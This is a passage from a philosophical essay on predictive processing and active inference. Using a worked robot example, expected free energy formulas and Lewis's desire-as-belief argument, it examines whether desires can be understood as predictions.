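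Yon and colleagues make a general version of this objection. They argue that precision in these models is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could update it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. For example, one state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Active inference models deal with this by assuming that agents suspend perception of their movements until the prediction comes true.

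Yon and colleagues cite evidence that people can monitor an action while performing it. For example, people can adjust a visually guided reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Someone reaching for a mug that starts to slide needs to know both where their hand is and where it should end up. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain might not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't think this can be true of every level.

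Klein reports a related absurdity in the many versions of the theory that treat what a person perceives as the brain's current best prediction. Taken literally, this would mean that people act because they hallucinate the state they are aiming for and thereby move towards it. Klein thinks predictions about actions would avoid the difficulty, because the organism could then have an accurate picture of both its problem and its progress.

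Yon and colleagues also use evidence from addiction. Some people feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they expect to be unrewarding. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can also have powerful urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are less damaging than the evidence about reaching. A defender can say that the addicted person predicts both that they will take the drug and that they won't enjoy it, which is consistent. Reaching is harder to explain because the hand can't be in both the desired position and the perceived one at once.

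Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2019) defends the view that a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. On this view, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, and some of those predictions can bring about action. As Junker and colleagues describe Clark's proposal, the motivating predictions are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what the person would observe if they acted in a certain way. They can differ in form and in how far into the future they extend.

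This suggests an answer to the problem of the reaching hand. The brain could have one prediction about where the hand will be in half a second and another about where it is now, each with a different precision. The person could then watch their hand while moving it. But visual evidence would revise only the prediction about the present position, so the two would have different directions of fit. Clark could still call both of them predictions, even if Yon and colleagues are right that one works as a belief and the other as a desire. They would then disagree less about how the brain works than about whether states with these different roles are different kinds of state.

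The theory also has to explain what assigns the precisions. Junker and colleagues warn against saying that an agent adjusts them as it sees fit, because that would put another agent with its own desires inside the first. They also raise the problem of ties. If a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay, its predictions of eating from each are equally precise, so precision gives it no reason to choose either one. A defender can suppose that some deeper prior always favours one bale, but this infers the donkey's preference from whatever it ends up doing.

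Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, use the term "first priors" for predictions that have priority in the brain's hierarchy. They propose that feelings help to set precision by changing how reliable an agent considers its predictions about the consequences of acting. This effect varies with context, so that people experience their surroundings as inviting certain actions. To someone who is cold, for example, a jumper on a chair stands out as something to put on.

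That is a plausible description of being cold, and it doesn't need a little person adjusting the weights. But it gives feeling a large part in deciding what the agent does. If feelings are themselves a product of prediction error, as Worley thinks, the explanation can stay within the predictive theory. If they have some other source, that source explains much of what prediction was supposed to explain.

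### Predictions people try to defeat

People often predict things they hope won't happen. Sun and Firestone describe someone going out for the night who predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much. So they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. The usual explanation is that they believe they will drink too much and don't want to. But if people act to fulfil their predictions, this one should make them drink more, and their friends, who now expect it too, should encourage them. Similarly, expecting a stock-market crash doesn't motivate people to cause one, and expecting a politician to lose doesn't make supporters campaign for the opponent.

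Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that people may not know their own predictions, so the drinker only seems to predict the worst. For this to be true, people would have to be very ignorant about themselves. The second is that the real prediction may be "I'll overdrink, or I'll prevent it like this". The theory then has to explain which alternatives go into the prediction and which of them the person fulfils, and it still doesn't cover the market crash.

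The arithmetic of precision suggests a better reply, which is that only predictions with a special kind of precision lead to action, and the prediction of a crash doesn't have it. This may be right, but it changes what "precision" means. An investor can be 95 per cent sure that the market will fall and do nothing to bring it down, yet might apply for a job with a 5 per cent chance of getting it. If precision explains both choices, it must be a weight that determines which outcomes the investor works towards, rather than how sure they are of each one. That weight sounds much like how strongly the investor wants each outcome.

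### From an error to a plan

Even an agent that resists revising its prediction has to find out what to do. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, asks how much information an error signal would carry. His example is a parent who offers a fussy toddler kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite, and gets "no" each time. The parent learns that each guess was wrong but not which food would be right, so the search can take a long time, which matters if the problem is an approaching lion.

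The error could carry more information. Someone who opens their front door and finds an elephant has to revise their model of the living room. If the brain sends up a full description of the error, it needs as much capacity as it would to describe the elephant directly. Sending less saves capacity but requires more rounds of guessing and checking. Klein accepts that this trade can be worthwhile, for instance in controlling movement or learning from rewards, but he doesn't think anyone can assume it is for motivation.

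Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher and critic of Worley's theory, also asked how a predictive system with some of its predictions frozen would learn to act strategically. Freezing a prediction seemed to him to produce a model of the world that is stuck with certain beliefs, but nothing that plans how to make them true.

Suppose a robot has a fixed prediction that its battery is full. The battery is at 40 per cent, and the charger is ten steps away. Each step uses power, so walking to the charger makes the error larger before it makes it smaller. An ordinary predictive system learns by comparing each prediction with the input for that moment and adjusting itself to reduce that moment's error. This procedure gives the first step no credit for the smaller error after the robot reaches the charger, so the robot could go on predicting a full battery until the battery ran flat.

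In Demski's view, a strategy requires a part of the system that works as a reinforcement learner, with the other part's prediction error as its reward signal. It would learn to choose early steps for their effect on later error. This could work, and a robot built this way would go and charge itself. But the part that steers would be a planner learning to get a result, and the frozen prediction would only define that result, as a set point does.

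Worley answered that the brain has no overall goal of learning or reducing error. Its fixed parts might keep their influence because of where they are connected, while the parts that learn freely affect behaviour only through narrow channels. This could explain why a fixed prediction isn't ignored, but not how the system finds the route to the charger. Kulveit's model explains this better, but only because it already contains a planner that its subsystems can influence.

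A fixed prediction can produce a strategy. Friston's simulated car planned its detour from a fixed belief about where it would end up, although it started with a correct model of how it moved. Demski's objection is only that training a system to predict each input accurately doesn't by itself give it this kind of planning.

Another participant in the discussion thought that Demski had overstated how short-sighted prediction is. Someone who hears people start to sing "Happy birthday" directly predicts the next moment, but also implicitly predicts the next thirty seconds. The brain stores sequences, and a prediction from a stored sequence extends as far as the sequence does. The participant agreed that such a system wouldn't learn to make its future inputs easier to predict, but tentatively suggested that it might tend to produce outputs that make the future match what it had already predicted,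 which is what a predictive system would need to control things too.

Junker and colleagues describe an early simulation by Friston and colleagues in which an agent first observed the correct sequence of actions without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. This suggests that a system that has learned a sequence by prediction can go on to carry it out.

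I think the reply succeeds for routines. A person who has made tea a thousand times may well be following a stored sequence, in which each step leads to the next without any calculation of benefits. The reply helps less when there is no sequence to follow, as when the robot's usual charger has disappeared and it needs to find another. Stored sequences also don't explain why an agent would act instead of revising its prediction. If the singers stop after the second line, a listener can supply the missing notes or learn that people sometimes stop, and the length of the prediction gives no reason to expect one response over the other.

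### Wishful thinking

An agent that uses one kind of state for both beliefs and desires risks believing what it wants to be true. The estimate of 19.7 degrees in a room at 17 is a mild case. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept something like this as a useful feature of minds. They admit that this optimism isn't rational in the classical sense, but cite William James's point that evidence for a belief sometimes appears only after someone has adopted it. This is true only of some beliefs. A nervous speaker who is confident that the talk will go well may give a better talk, but believing that an empty wallet has money in it won't put any there.

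Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, grants that people sometimes engage in wishful thinking, but he thinks it happens much less than it might. For example, he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a large wad of cash. His explanation is that the brain updates its model of the world to predict sensory input, regardless of how rewarding a belief would be, while another part of the brain, the critic, learns to estimate future reward. The model can then represent the wallet as empty while the critic assigns a high value to a full one, and the person goes to work instead of checking the wallet again.

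Byrnes therefore thinks a good solution keeps plans and desires separate from beliefs, and updates them in different ways. In his view, advocates of the free energy principle make wishful thinking harder to avoid by putting everything into one framework. One defender replied that free-energy agents and reinforcement learners can be translated into each other, given a suitable reward function and method of inference, even when they can observe only part of their world. This may well be correct, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's complaint, which is about which parts of an agent learn from which signals. Two agents may differ in this even if they can be described with the same mathematics.

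Demski pointed out that people plan differently for outcomes they predict and outcomes they want. Someone who predicts an outcome tends to consider only the cases where it happens, and may rely on it, while someone who wants it pays close attention to the ways it could fail. For example, a traveller who predicts that the train will be on time books a tight connection, but one who badly wants to arrive on time also looks up the next train. If wanting were a firmer kind of predicting, the traveller who cared more should be less likely to look up the next train.

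In a recent online exchange about the same question in more general terms, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, rejected the idea that people merely predict their actions and then watch them happen. He does think that some processes in the brain use a bit of predictive machinery to send control signals, which he considers a quirk of bad design. But he maintains that prediction and planning are very different kinds of cognitive work. He compared equations that add the two together to a town sign showing the sum of the town's elevation, population and founding year.

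Given this distinction, the machinery claim could be partly true even if the bold version of the theory is false. For example, the brain might move an arm by predicting the feeling of having moved it, but choose the movement in some other way.

Another participant partly disagreed. When an agent has only a few possible actions, it can predict the results of each and choose. But someone writing a blog post can't consider every possible string of characters, so they have to decide piece by piece. Whether to aim the post at readers like Alice or readers like Bob depends on whether it will contain a certain idea. The writer therefore has to predict a decision they haven't made yet, which may in turn depend on who the readers are. The participant described switching back and forth between asking "shall I include this?" and "am I likely to end up including it?". According to a further comment,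 this may be unavoidable for any intelligent agent, because the more intelligent it is, the harder its own behaviour is to predict.

These examples make a good case that planners need predictions about themselves, and that planning and prediction can depend on each other. They don't show that the two are the same activity. A writer who asks whether they are likely to include an idea can check their earlier posts, and might find that they nearly always cut this sort of thing. But that record doesn't settle whether to include the idea, and they may decide to keep it this time.

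## Are preferences written as predictions still predictions?

If an agent keeps predicting a warm room despite evidence that the room is cold, the prediction may lead it to heat the room, but it is a poor estimate of the current temperature. In 2015 Friston and several co-authors published a model that uses separate probability distributions for guiding action and for estimating what will happen. One distribution represents what the agent expects to observe if it follows a given plan, and the other represents the outcomes it prefers. The agent scores the plan by comparing the two.

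Junker and colleagues think that this paper started a second theory under the old name. They call the older theory "optimistic predictive processing" and the newer one "preference predictive processing", and complain that critics and defenders have both treated the two as one. The newer theory looks much more like ordinary talk of beliefs and desires. But its preferences are still probabilities, and Friston still describes them as prior beliefs. In the 2015 paper, a preferred outcome, such as arriving at a destination, is one that the agent expects, before it has any evidence, to bring about through its own behaviour.

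### Scoring a plan

Suppose a small robot moves around a building where some rooms have a red lamp and the others have a blue one. It can see the colour of the light but not which room it is in, and it prefers red. Before it moves, it considers several plans and gives each one a score, the expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o; C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

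Here $\pi$ is the plan, $o$ is an observation (a colour), and $s$ is a hidden state of the world (a room). $Q(o \mid \pi)$ is the robot's forecast of the colours it will see if it follows the plan. $P(o; C)$ is the distribution of preferred outcomes, specified by the numbers $C$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero only when they match. Theorists call this first term the risk.

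The second term is the ambiguity. $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of each colour in a given room, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the colour is once the room is fixed. $\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}$ averages this entropy over the rooms the robot expects to reach. A room whose lamp flickers at random between red and blue adds to the ambiguity, because the robot can infer little from the colour there about where it is. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives turning on a light in the dark as an example of an action that reduces ambiguity.

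A low score is good. The robot converts the scores into probabilities for its plans with the softmax function:

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma(-G(\pi))$$

The robot needs only three tables of numbers, or matrices, for this calculation. $A$ contains the probability of each observation in each state, such as how often a certain room looks red. $B$ contains the probability that an action will take the robot from one state to another. These two matrices hold the robot's beliefs about the world. The third, $C$, contains the outcomes the robot prefers.

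*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) writes the score directly in terms of these matrices, which makes the division of labour easy to see. If $s$ now stands for the list of probabilities that the robot will be in each room, the forecast of colours is the product $As$, and the risk is

$$(As) \cdot (\ln As - \ln C)$$

The robot makes the forecast from its beliefs and uses $C$ only when it compares the forecast with its preferences. The version of the score in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) also contains two "novelty" terms, neither of which is about $C$. They favour plans that are likely to improve the agent's knowledge of how states produce observations, which is in $A$, and how actions change states, which is in $B$.

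### When 80 per cent beats certainty

Let $C$ give red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. Suppose also that the lamps never flicker, so the ambiguity of every plan is zero and only the risk matters. The robot can go through an open door to a room that is certainly red. It can try a sticky door, which will let it into a red room eight times out of ten and otherwise leave it in a blue one. Or it can go down a corridor that leads to a red room one time in ten. The risk of the sticky door is

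$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

The corridor has a risk of 1.758, so the robot will usually avoid it. But the open door's risk, 0.105, is higher than the sticky door's. The softmax function gives the sticky door a probability of about 47 per cent, the open door 44 per cent and the corridor 8 per cent. Although the robot prefers red, it is slightly more likely to choose the sticky door, with its one-in-five chance of blue, than the open door, which gives red for certain.

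An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the open door. The usual translation sets the utility of a colour to the logarithm of its preferred probability, $u(o) = \ln P(o; C)$, so red has a utility of −0.105 and blue −2.303. Splitting the logarithm in the risk shows where the two rules separate:

$$D_{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o; C)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[u(o)] - H[Q(o \mid \pi)]$$

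Minimising risk therefore means maximising expected utility plus the entropy of the forecast. Plans score higher when they lead to the colour the robot prefers, and also when the robot can't foresee their result. The numbers for the three plans satisfy the equation, apart from rounding.

| Plan | Chance of red | Expected utility | Entropy of forecast | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky door | 0.8 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
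| Open door | 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Corridor | 0.1 | −2.083 | 0.325 | 1.758 |

The preference for uncertainty makes more sense once the ambiguity term is back in the formula. The entropy of the forecast minus the ambiguity is the expected information gain, which is how much the robot expects to learn about the hidden state from the observation. So the full score rewards both expected utility and information, which *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* calls extrinsic and intrinsic value. The robot will learn something from seeing what is behind the sticky door, but it already knows what colour it will find behind the open one.

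This curiosity is sensible if the robot can use what it learns. But the score rewards information even when it has no use, so the robot would still favour the sticky door on its last move before someone switched it off for good.

### Are priors and utilities two ways of writing the same goal?

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both active inference and AI safety, claims that a prior distribution and a utility function are equivalent ways of specifying a goal, with a direct mathematical mapping between them. He was replying to an argument that AI systems built on predictive processing would be safe. If he is right, it makes no substantive difference whether a theorist gives an agent preferences or predictions.

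Anyone who has the utilities can write down the corresponding distribution, but the robot's choice shows that the two can lead to different behaviour. Better utilities won't fix this. Expected utility changes in a straight line as the chance of red rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, so the best plan is the one with either the lowest or the highest chance of red, unless the robot likes both colours equally and all three plans tie. No pair of utilities for red and blue can therefore make the sticky door the single best plan.

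Doubling every utility shows the same difference. It doesn't change how an agent that maximises expected utility ranks its options. In the newer models, it changes the preferred distribution to about 0.99 for red and 0.01 for blue. The risk is then 0.39 for the sticky door and 0.01 for the open door, so the ranking reverses.

Millidge supports his claim with the complete class theorem, which Friston also used when he expressed all costs as beliefs. But the theorem is about agents that minimise expected cost, and it doesn't imply that they would make the same choices if they instead tried to match the preferred distribution.

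Some of the best evidence against the general claim is in Millidge's own work. In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) distinguish two things that "achieving one's goals" could mean under uncertainty. An agent with an "evidence objective" maximises the expected logarithm of the desired distribution, which is expected utility. An agent with a "divergence objective" makes its expected future match the desired distribution, which is the risk term alone. They show that the two objectives differ by the entropy of the expected future and coincide in the limit where the desired distribution is sharply peaked. For example, if the robot's preferences were 0.999 for red and 0.001 for blue, the open door would have a risk of 0.001 and the sticky door 0.88.

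Millidge and colleagues count the difference in favour of divergence objectives, because people sometimes behave in a similar way. When one option wins 90 per cent of the time and another wins 10 per cent, people often pick the worse one about a tenth of the time. This matching wins 82 per cent of the time, while always picking the better option would win 90 per cent. Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching does worse in simple, stable tasks but may help in a changing world, where an agent needs to keep checking its alternatives. They may be right, but the difference is still a reason to think that the two objectives describe different agents.

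Even indifference changes when it is written as a prediction. In utility theory, an agent that doesn't care about colour gives red and blue the same utility, so every plan ties. The obvious way to write this as a prediction is to give each colour a preferred probability of 0.5. The robot would then try to see an even mixture of red and blue, and the open door would become the worst of the three plans, with a risk of 0.69.

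*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats having no preference over a variable as liking whatever the agent predicts will happen. The preferred distribution is then the same as the forecast, so the risk is zero for every plan. This is the one case in which the preferences really are the agent's predictions about what it will observe, and here they have no influence on what it does.

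### Wanting red in a blue world

Junker and colleagues use an agent much like the robot to argue for keeping beliefs and desires separate. The agent prefers red and starts out knowing nothing about where the colours are. It explores and finds only blue. It correctly concludes that its world is blue and records this in $A$, while $C$ still favours red. They call this a Humean agent, after the view associated with David Hume that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

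Once the robot knows that every room it can reach is blue, every plan has the same risk, $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.303. It still prefers red as much as before, but the preference gives it no reason to choose one plan over another. If it then discovers the corridor with a one-in-ten chance of red, the plan to go there has a risk of 1.758, so the robot becomes more likely to go there than to stay among the blue rooms. An agent with only one distribution for both preferences and predictions would have had to give up either its motivation or an accurate view of its world.

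In this literature, a belief is any probability distribution over a set of states, so Friston's use of the word doesn't settle the question. Junker and colleagues point out that such a belief can have either direction of fit, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. The agent uses $C$ as the benchmark for choosing plans and doesn't correct it when the world turns out to be blue. In their view, a state used this way is a desire, whatever its mathematical form.

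The separation also makes inner conflict easier to describe. Someone on a diet looks at a slice of cake. On the older theory, she has to stubbornly predict that she won't eat it. On the newer theory, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan that keeps to the diet, because she has given that plan a high precision. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* represents this precision as a number that multiplies $G$ before the softmax. The number controls how closely the agent follows its ranking of plans, not how sure it is about the world. With a multiplier of 50, the robot would choose the sticky door about 95 per cent of the time instead of 47 per cent.

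The argument depends on $C$ changing in its own way. Some researchers have built agents that learn to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and colleagues object that such an agent would gradually come to want what it expects, so storing its preferences and expectations in separate matrices would no longer help.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer defended a similar reading in 2022, using simulations of an agent in a dark room. According to Junker and colleagues, the three argued that some terms in expected free energy play the same role as desires in everyday psychology, so one can accept the mathematics and still talk about what people want.

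The robot's numbers show how such an agent could leave its dark room, if light replaces red and darkness replaces blue. The agent knows that the room will stay dark, so staying has a risk of 2.303. A door that leads to light 80 per cent of the time has a risk of 0.044, so the agent will probably go through it. If $C$ favoured darkness by 0.9 to 0.1, as it might for an animal adapted to caves, staying would have a risk of 0.105 and leaving 1.363. Under the formula, an agent might also leave because it expects to learn something outside.

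This explains why an agent would leave a dark room instead of getting used to it, which Friston's first reply to the dark room problem left open. Getting used to the dark changes the agent's beliefs about what it will see there, but it doesn't change $C$. The drawback is that saying the agent leaves because $C$ favours light is very close to saying it leaves because it wants light.

### Is it a belief about what one will do?

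Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view in their 2022 textbook on active inference, which Junker and colleagues quote. They hold that an agent that scores plans by expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. Preferring a course of action, they say, is just believing that one will take it and have certain experiences along the way. They admit that this seems strange to anyone used to separating value from belief.

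*Active inference* gives a proof by contradiction that an active inference agent must have a prior belief that it will choose plans with low expected free energy. Without that belief, the agent might infer that it was following some other kind of plan, and follow it. It would then not be an active inference agent, which contradicts the starting assumption. The proof succeeds because its conclusion is already contained in the definition of an active inference agent. It gives no reason to think that a person considering whether to go home is an agent of this kind.

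The mathematics gives the view some support, because $Q(\pi)$ is a probability distribution over the robot's own plans. If the robot picked its plan at random according to these probabilities, it would go through the sticky door 47 per cent of the time, so $Q(\pi)$ would be an accurate forecast of its behaviour.

But in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the agent instead adds up the probabilities of the plans that recommend each action and takes the action with the highest total. The robot would then go through the sticky door every time it faced this choice, even though it gave that plan a probability of only 0.47. That probability would be a poor forecast of the robot's behaviour, but it could still be used to rank the plans.

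$C$ is harder to treat as a belief when every room is blue, because the robot then forecasts blue under every plan. If $C$ is also a belief about what it will see, the robot is certain that it will see blue and also thinks red 90 per cent likely. People hold contradictory beliefs, but they usually feel some pressure to give one up when they notice. Nothing in the robot pushes either distribution towards the other. It uses the gap between them to score its plans, which makes more sense if $C$ is a wish than if it is a second forecast.

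A 2026 paper with the same main title, *Active inference*, considers the framework as a way of describing agency in AI systems and supports Junker and colleagues' view. It describes preferences as encoding what an agent wants and beliefs as encoding what it thinks is true. I think this is the better reading. Parr and colleagues can still say that the robot predicts its own actions, but that prediction depends on $C$, so $C$ can't consist of it.

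### Two distributions with one symbol

Some of the confusion comes from notation. Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that writers on active inference often leave out the $C$ and write the preferred outcomes as $P(o)$. These writers sometimes also leave out the $m$ in a different distribution, $P(o \mid m)$, where $m$ is the agent's generative model, so both distributions are written as $P(o)$.

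The second quantity is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability the model gives an observation after averaging over all the hidden states that could produce it. Suppose the robot thinks it is 95 per cent likely to be in a blue room. If the lamps don't flicker, its model gives blue a marginal likelihood of 0.95, while $C$ gives blue 0.1. No single distribution can give blue both probabilities. Champion and colleagues conclude that the preferred outcomes are not part of the generative model, because the model's only distribution over observations is the marginal likelihood.

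Other work treats preferences and predictions as the same. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes the expected logarithm of prior preferences as log evidence, and associates it with reward in psychology and utility in economics. Champion and colleagues also quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston, which compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm existing beliefs. The comparison fits an agent that expects its preferred outcomes, but the robot in the blue building is more like a scientist who badly wants a drug to work, expects it to fail, and looks for the dose most likely to work.

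The distinction also weakens the argument of *What is value*, whose appeal was that perception and action both collected evidence for one model. If the preferences are outside the model, an agent acting on them is no longer collecting evidence for its model of the world in the same sense. Millidge and colleagues accept this. They write that Bayesian inference by itself contains no notion of reward or goals, so they add a "separate and exogenous 'desire distribution'".

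Champion and colleagues replace the ambiguous notation with two named distributions, a forecast of what will happen and a target that encodes what the agent wants to reach. This is clearer, but it uncovers a technical problem. The literature contains four formulas for expected free energy, which writers often treat as interchangeable:

- The risk can compare the forecast of observations with the preferred observations, with the ambiguity added, as in the formula for the robot.
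- The risk can instead compare the forecast of hidden states with preferred states, again with the ambiguity added.
- The score can combine information gain with the value of the expected observations.
- It can combine the entropy of the expected states with a term for how well the expected states and observations fit the target.

Champion and colleagues can derive all four from the first formula, but only if the target has the same relation between states and observations as the agent's model of the world. This condition allows any preferences when each observation identifies the state, but otherwise it restricts them. Suppose the lamps flicker, so that a "red" room looks red 80 per cent of the time and a "blue" room looks red 30 per cent of the time. The robot will see red between 30 and 80 per cent of the time, whatever mixture of rooms it aims for, so the condition rules out a preference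 for seeing red 90 per cent of the time.

This would be an awkward restriction on human desires. Someone with permanent ringing in their ears may never have experienced silence, and may not believe that any situation would bring it, but they can still wish for it. Under the restriction, silence couldn't be their target, because no state in their model produces it.

A theorist can avoid the restriction by using only the first formula and giving up the claim that all four agree. But according to Champion and colleagues, nobody has yet given that formula a rigorous justification. The second formula has one, but only two of the four can be derived from it. So Junker and colleagues' finding that beliefs and desires are independent in the newer models is secure only for some versions of the mathematics.

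### If any goal fits

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* claims, in favour of the theory, that any scheme that optimises some objective can be recast as minimising surprise, if one specifies the optimal values as the agent's preferences. A critic could use the same claim as an objection. If one neighbour gives most of her income away and another saves nearly all of his, a modeller can watch them and then write a $C$ for each that fits what they do. The modeller could have done this equally well if the neighbours had swapped habits.

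The 2026 *Active inference* paper adds that such an agent always decides by optimising expected free energy, so any unexpected behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model. An observer who is free to adjust all three can explain any behaviour. The same is true of everyday explanations, as Van de Cruys and colleagues pointed out in reply to an earlier version of this objection. But the newer models were supposed to explain what desires are, so they need to do better than everyday explanations.

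The free energy principle doesn't help much here. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the first, living things survive because they contain mechanisms that minimise free energy, a claim that could be false. On the second, anything that persists can be described as if it minimised free energy, including rocks and drops of oil. The second reading is easier to defend but puts no limits on what the mechanism is. It is compatible with a brain that has goals and desires, and it can't show that these are really predictions.

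The newer models do rule out some preferences, however. Suppose a person would rather have £100 for certain than any gamble on winning it, and would rather have an 80 per cent chance of it than a 10 per cent chance. These preferences are ordinary, and an expected-utility theorist can describe them by giving £100 more utility than nothing. The risk term can't reproduce them if the only outcomes are winning and not winning, and the person learns nothing from the result except whether they have won. If $C$ gives the £100 a probability of 0.95, the model ranks a 95 per cent chance above certainty, and any other probability below 1 leads to a similar problem. If $C$ gives it a probability of exactly 1, every gamble has an infinite risk, so the model can't rank 80 per cent above 10.

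This would be hard to detect in practice. With a preferred probability of 0.999, the model scores a 99.9 per cent chance only 0.001 higher than certainty, so the softmax function would make the choice nearly random. A defender could also say that real choices always involve more than these two outcomes. Still, the example shows that the formula does more than redescribe choices. It fixes the rate at which information trades off against preferred outcomes, and researchers could find that people don't trade them off at that rate.

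None of this depends on calling the preferred outcomes predictions. Demski's suggestion to speak of "some kind of error" and leave out prediction fits the newer models even better than Worley's theory. The robot in the all-blue building predicts blue and sees blue, so its prediction error is zero, yet every plan it considers has a risk of 2.303. The quantity that makes it explore the corridor is an error only in the sense that the robot's forecast is far from its target.

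The robot still needs prediction to act on its preference for red. Without $A$ and $B$, it couldn't tell which door leads where. But if someone swapped the two numbers in $C$ and changed nothing else, the robot would use the same predictions to look for a blue room.

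## Where do the targets come from, and how do they change?

The robot in the coloured building looks for red because somebody wrote 0.9 next to red in its table of preferred outcomes, but nobody writes such a table for a person. People also change what they want, and Colin Klein thinks a theory with only predictions can't explain both this and why anyone acts.

He developed the argument in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), and Junker and colleagues set out its steps. The prediction is again "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and it has to persist despite contrary evidence to make a thirsty woman look for a drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to give up the prediction quickly.

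She could have a special rule for revising the prediction when she learns about the contamination. But that rule can't be Bayesian updating, the standard way of changing a probability in response to evidence, because it would apply to all the evidence. Hours of thirst without a drink are evidence against "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Suppose the prediction is based on 100 thirsty occasions, and she drank on 99 of them. If she then gets thirsty 100 times in a desert with nothing to drink, its probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.5. If the prediction is her desire, her desire for water has also halved. A prediction based on a million occasions would barely change in the desert, but it would also barely change when she read a notice on the tap about the contamination.

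Adding exceptions to the prediction doesn't help here, just as it didn't with religious fasts. She would need an exception for nearly every situation she might face, and Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that beliefs are this complex. On a Humean theory, which treats beliefs and desires as separate, she simply comes to prefer shop-bought drinks to tap water, and her other beliefs stay the same.

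The example is less damaging than it looks, because drinking from the tap is only a means. Her stubborn prediction could be that she is neither thirsty nor ill. She can then use her model of the world to work out that drinking from the tap now leads to illness and drinking from a bottle doesn't. She needs no list of exceptions, since anything she learns about water can change how she reaches the same target. The models with preferred outcomes already work this way. The notice on the tap would change the agent's beliefs about what drinking from it leads to, without changing $C$.

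But the things people want for their own sake also change. Someone who never noticed birds may take up birdwatching at fifty and get up at four in the morning to look for a bittern. Learning a better way to stay warm or fed doesn't explain this. The theory would still have to explain how seeing a bittern became one of the "first priors" that Kiverstein and colleagues describe.

### Lewis on desire and belief

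Klein's argument builds on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "any values can go with any credences". A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) opens with a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this appointment would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you did want to hire the best candidate, but that this desire was "cold", meaning that you took no pleasure in the thought.

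His opponent could reply that the cold desire always matches the belief, at least in rational people. Lewis wrote this as an equation:

$$V(A) = Cr(A^*)$$

Here $A$ is any claim, such as "Meane gets the job", and $A^*$ is the claim that it would be good if $A$ were true. $V(A)$ is how much you value $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Cr$ is your credence. If you are 70 per cent sure that it would be good if Meane got the job, you should value that outcome at 0.7.

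The simplest version of his argument, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999), needs one more premise, which other philosophers call Invariance. It holds that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how much you value $A$. After you learn that Meane got the job, the equation sets your value at $Cr(A^* \mid A)$, your credence that the appointment is good given that it happened. By Invariance this has to equal the value you started with, so

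$$Cr(A^*) = Cr(A^* \mid A)$$

In other words, whether the appointment would be good has to be independent, in your mind, of whether it happens. You may well start out that way. Suppose you give the same credence to all four combinations:

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meane doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both sides of the equation are then 1/2. Now a colleague who has seen the result and knows Meane much better than you do tells you that Meane got the job, or that it would be good if Meane did, or both. This rules out the bottom right cell. Bayesian updating keeps the other three in proportion, so each is now 1/3. Your credence that the appointment would be good rises to 2/3. But the two cells in the top row are still equal, so your credence that it would be good given that it happened is still 1/2.

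The equation now requires you to value the appointment at 2/3, and to lower this to 1/2 if you learn that it took place. Invariance rules out this change. Lewis concluded that we must reject the equation, because the alternative is to give up Bayesian updating. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If you had started with a credence of 0.1 in each claim, independently, the same news would have raised $Cr(A^*)$ to 0.53 and left $Cr(A^* \mid A)$ at 0.1.

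Lewis's theorem concerns the belief that $A$ is good, whereas the predictive account concerns the belief that $A$ will happen, so the theorem bears on the account only indirectly and doesn't refute it. The corresponding equation for prediction would be $V(A) = Cr(A)$, which has an obvious problem. You would value the appointment most once you were certain of it, and bad news about Meane's chances would make you care less. Stubborn predictions avoid this because the agent doesn't update them on the evidence, but that same failure to update causes trouble when the water is contaminated.

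### Ways out of Lewis's result

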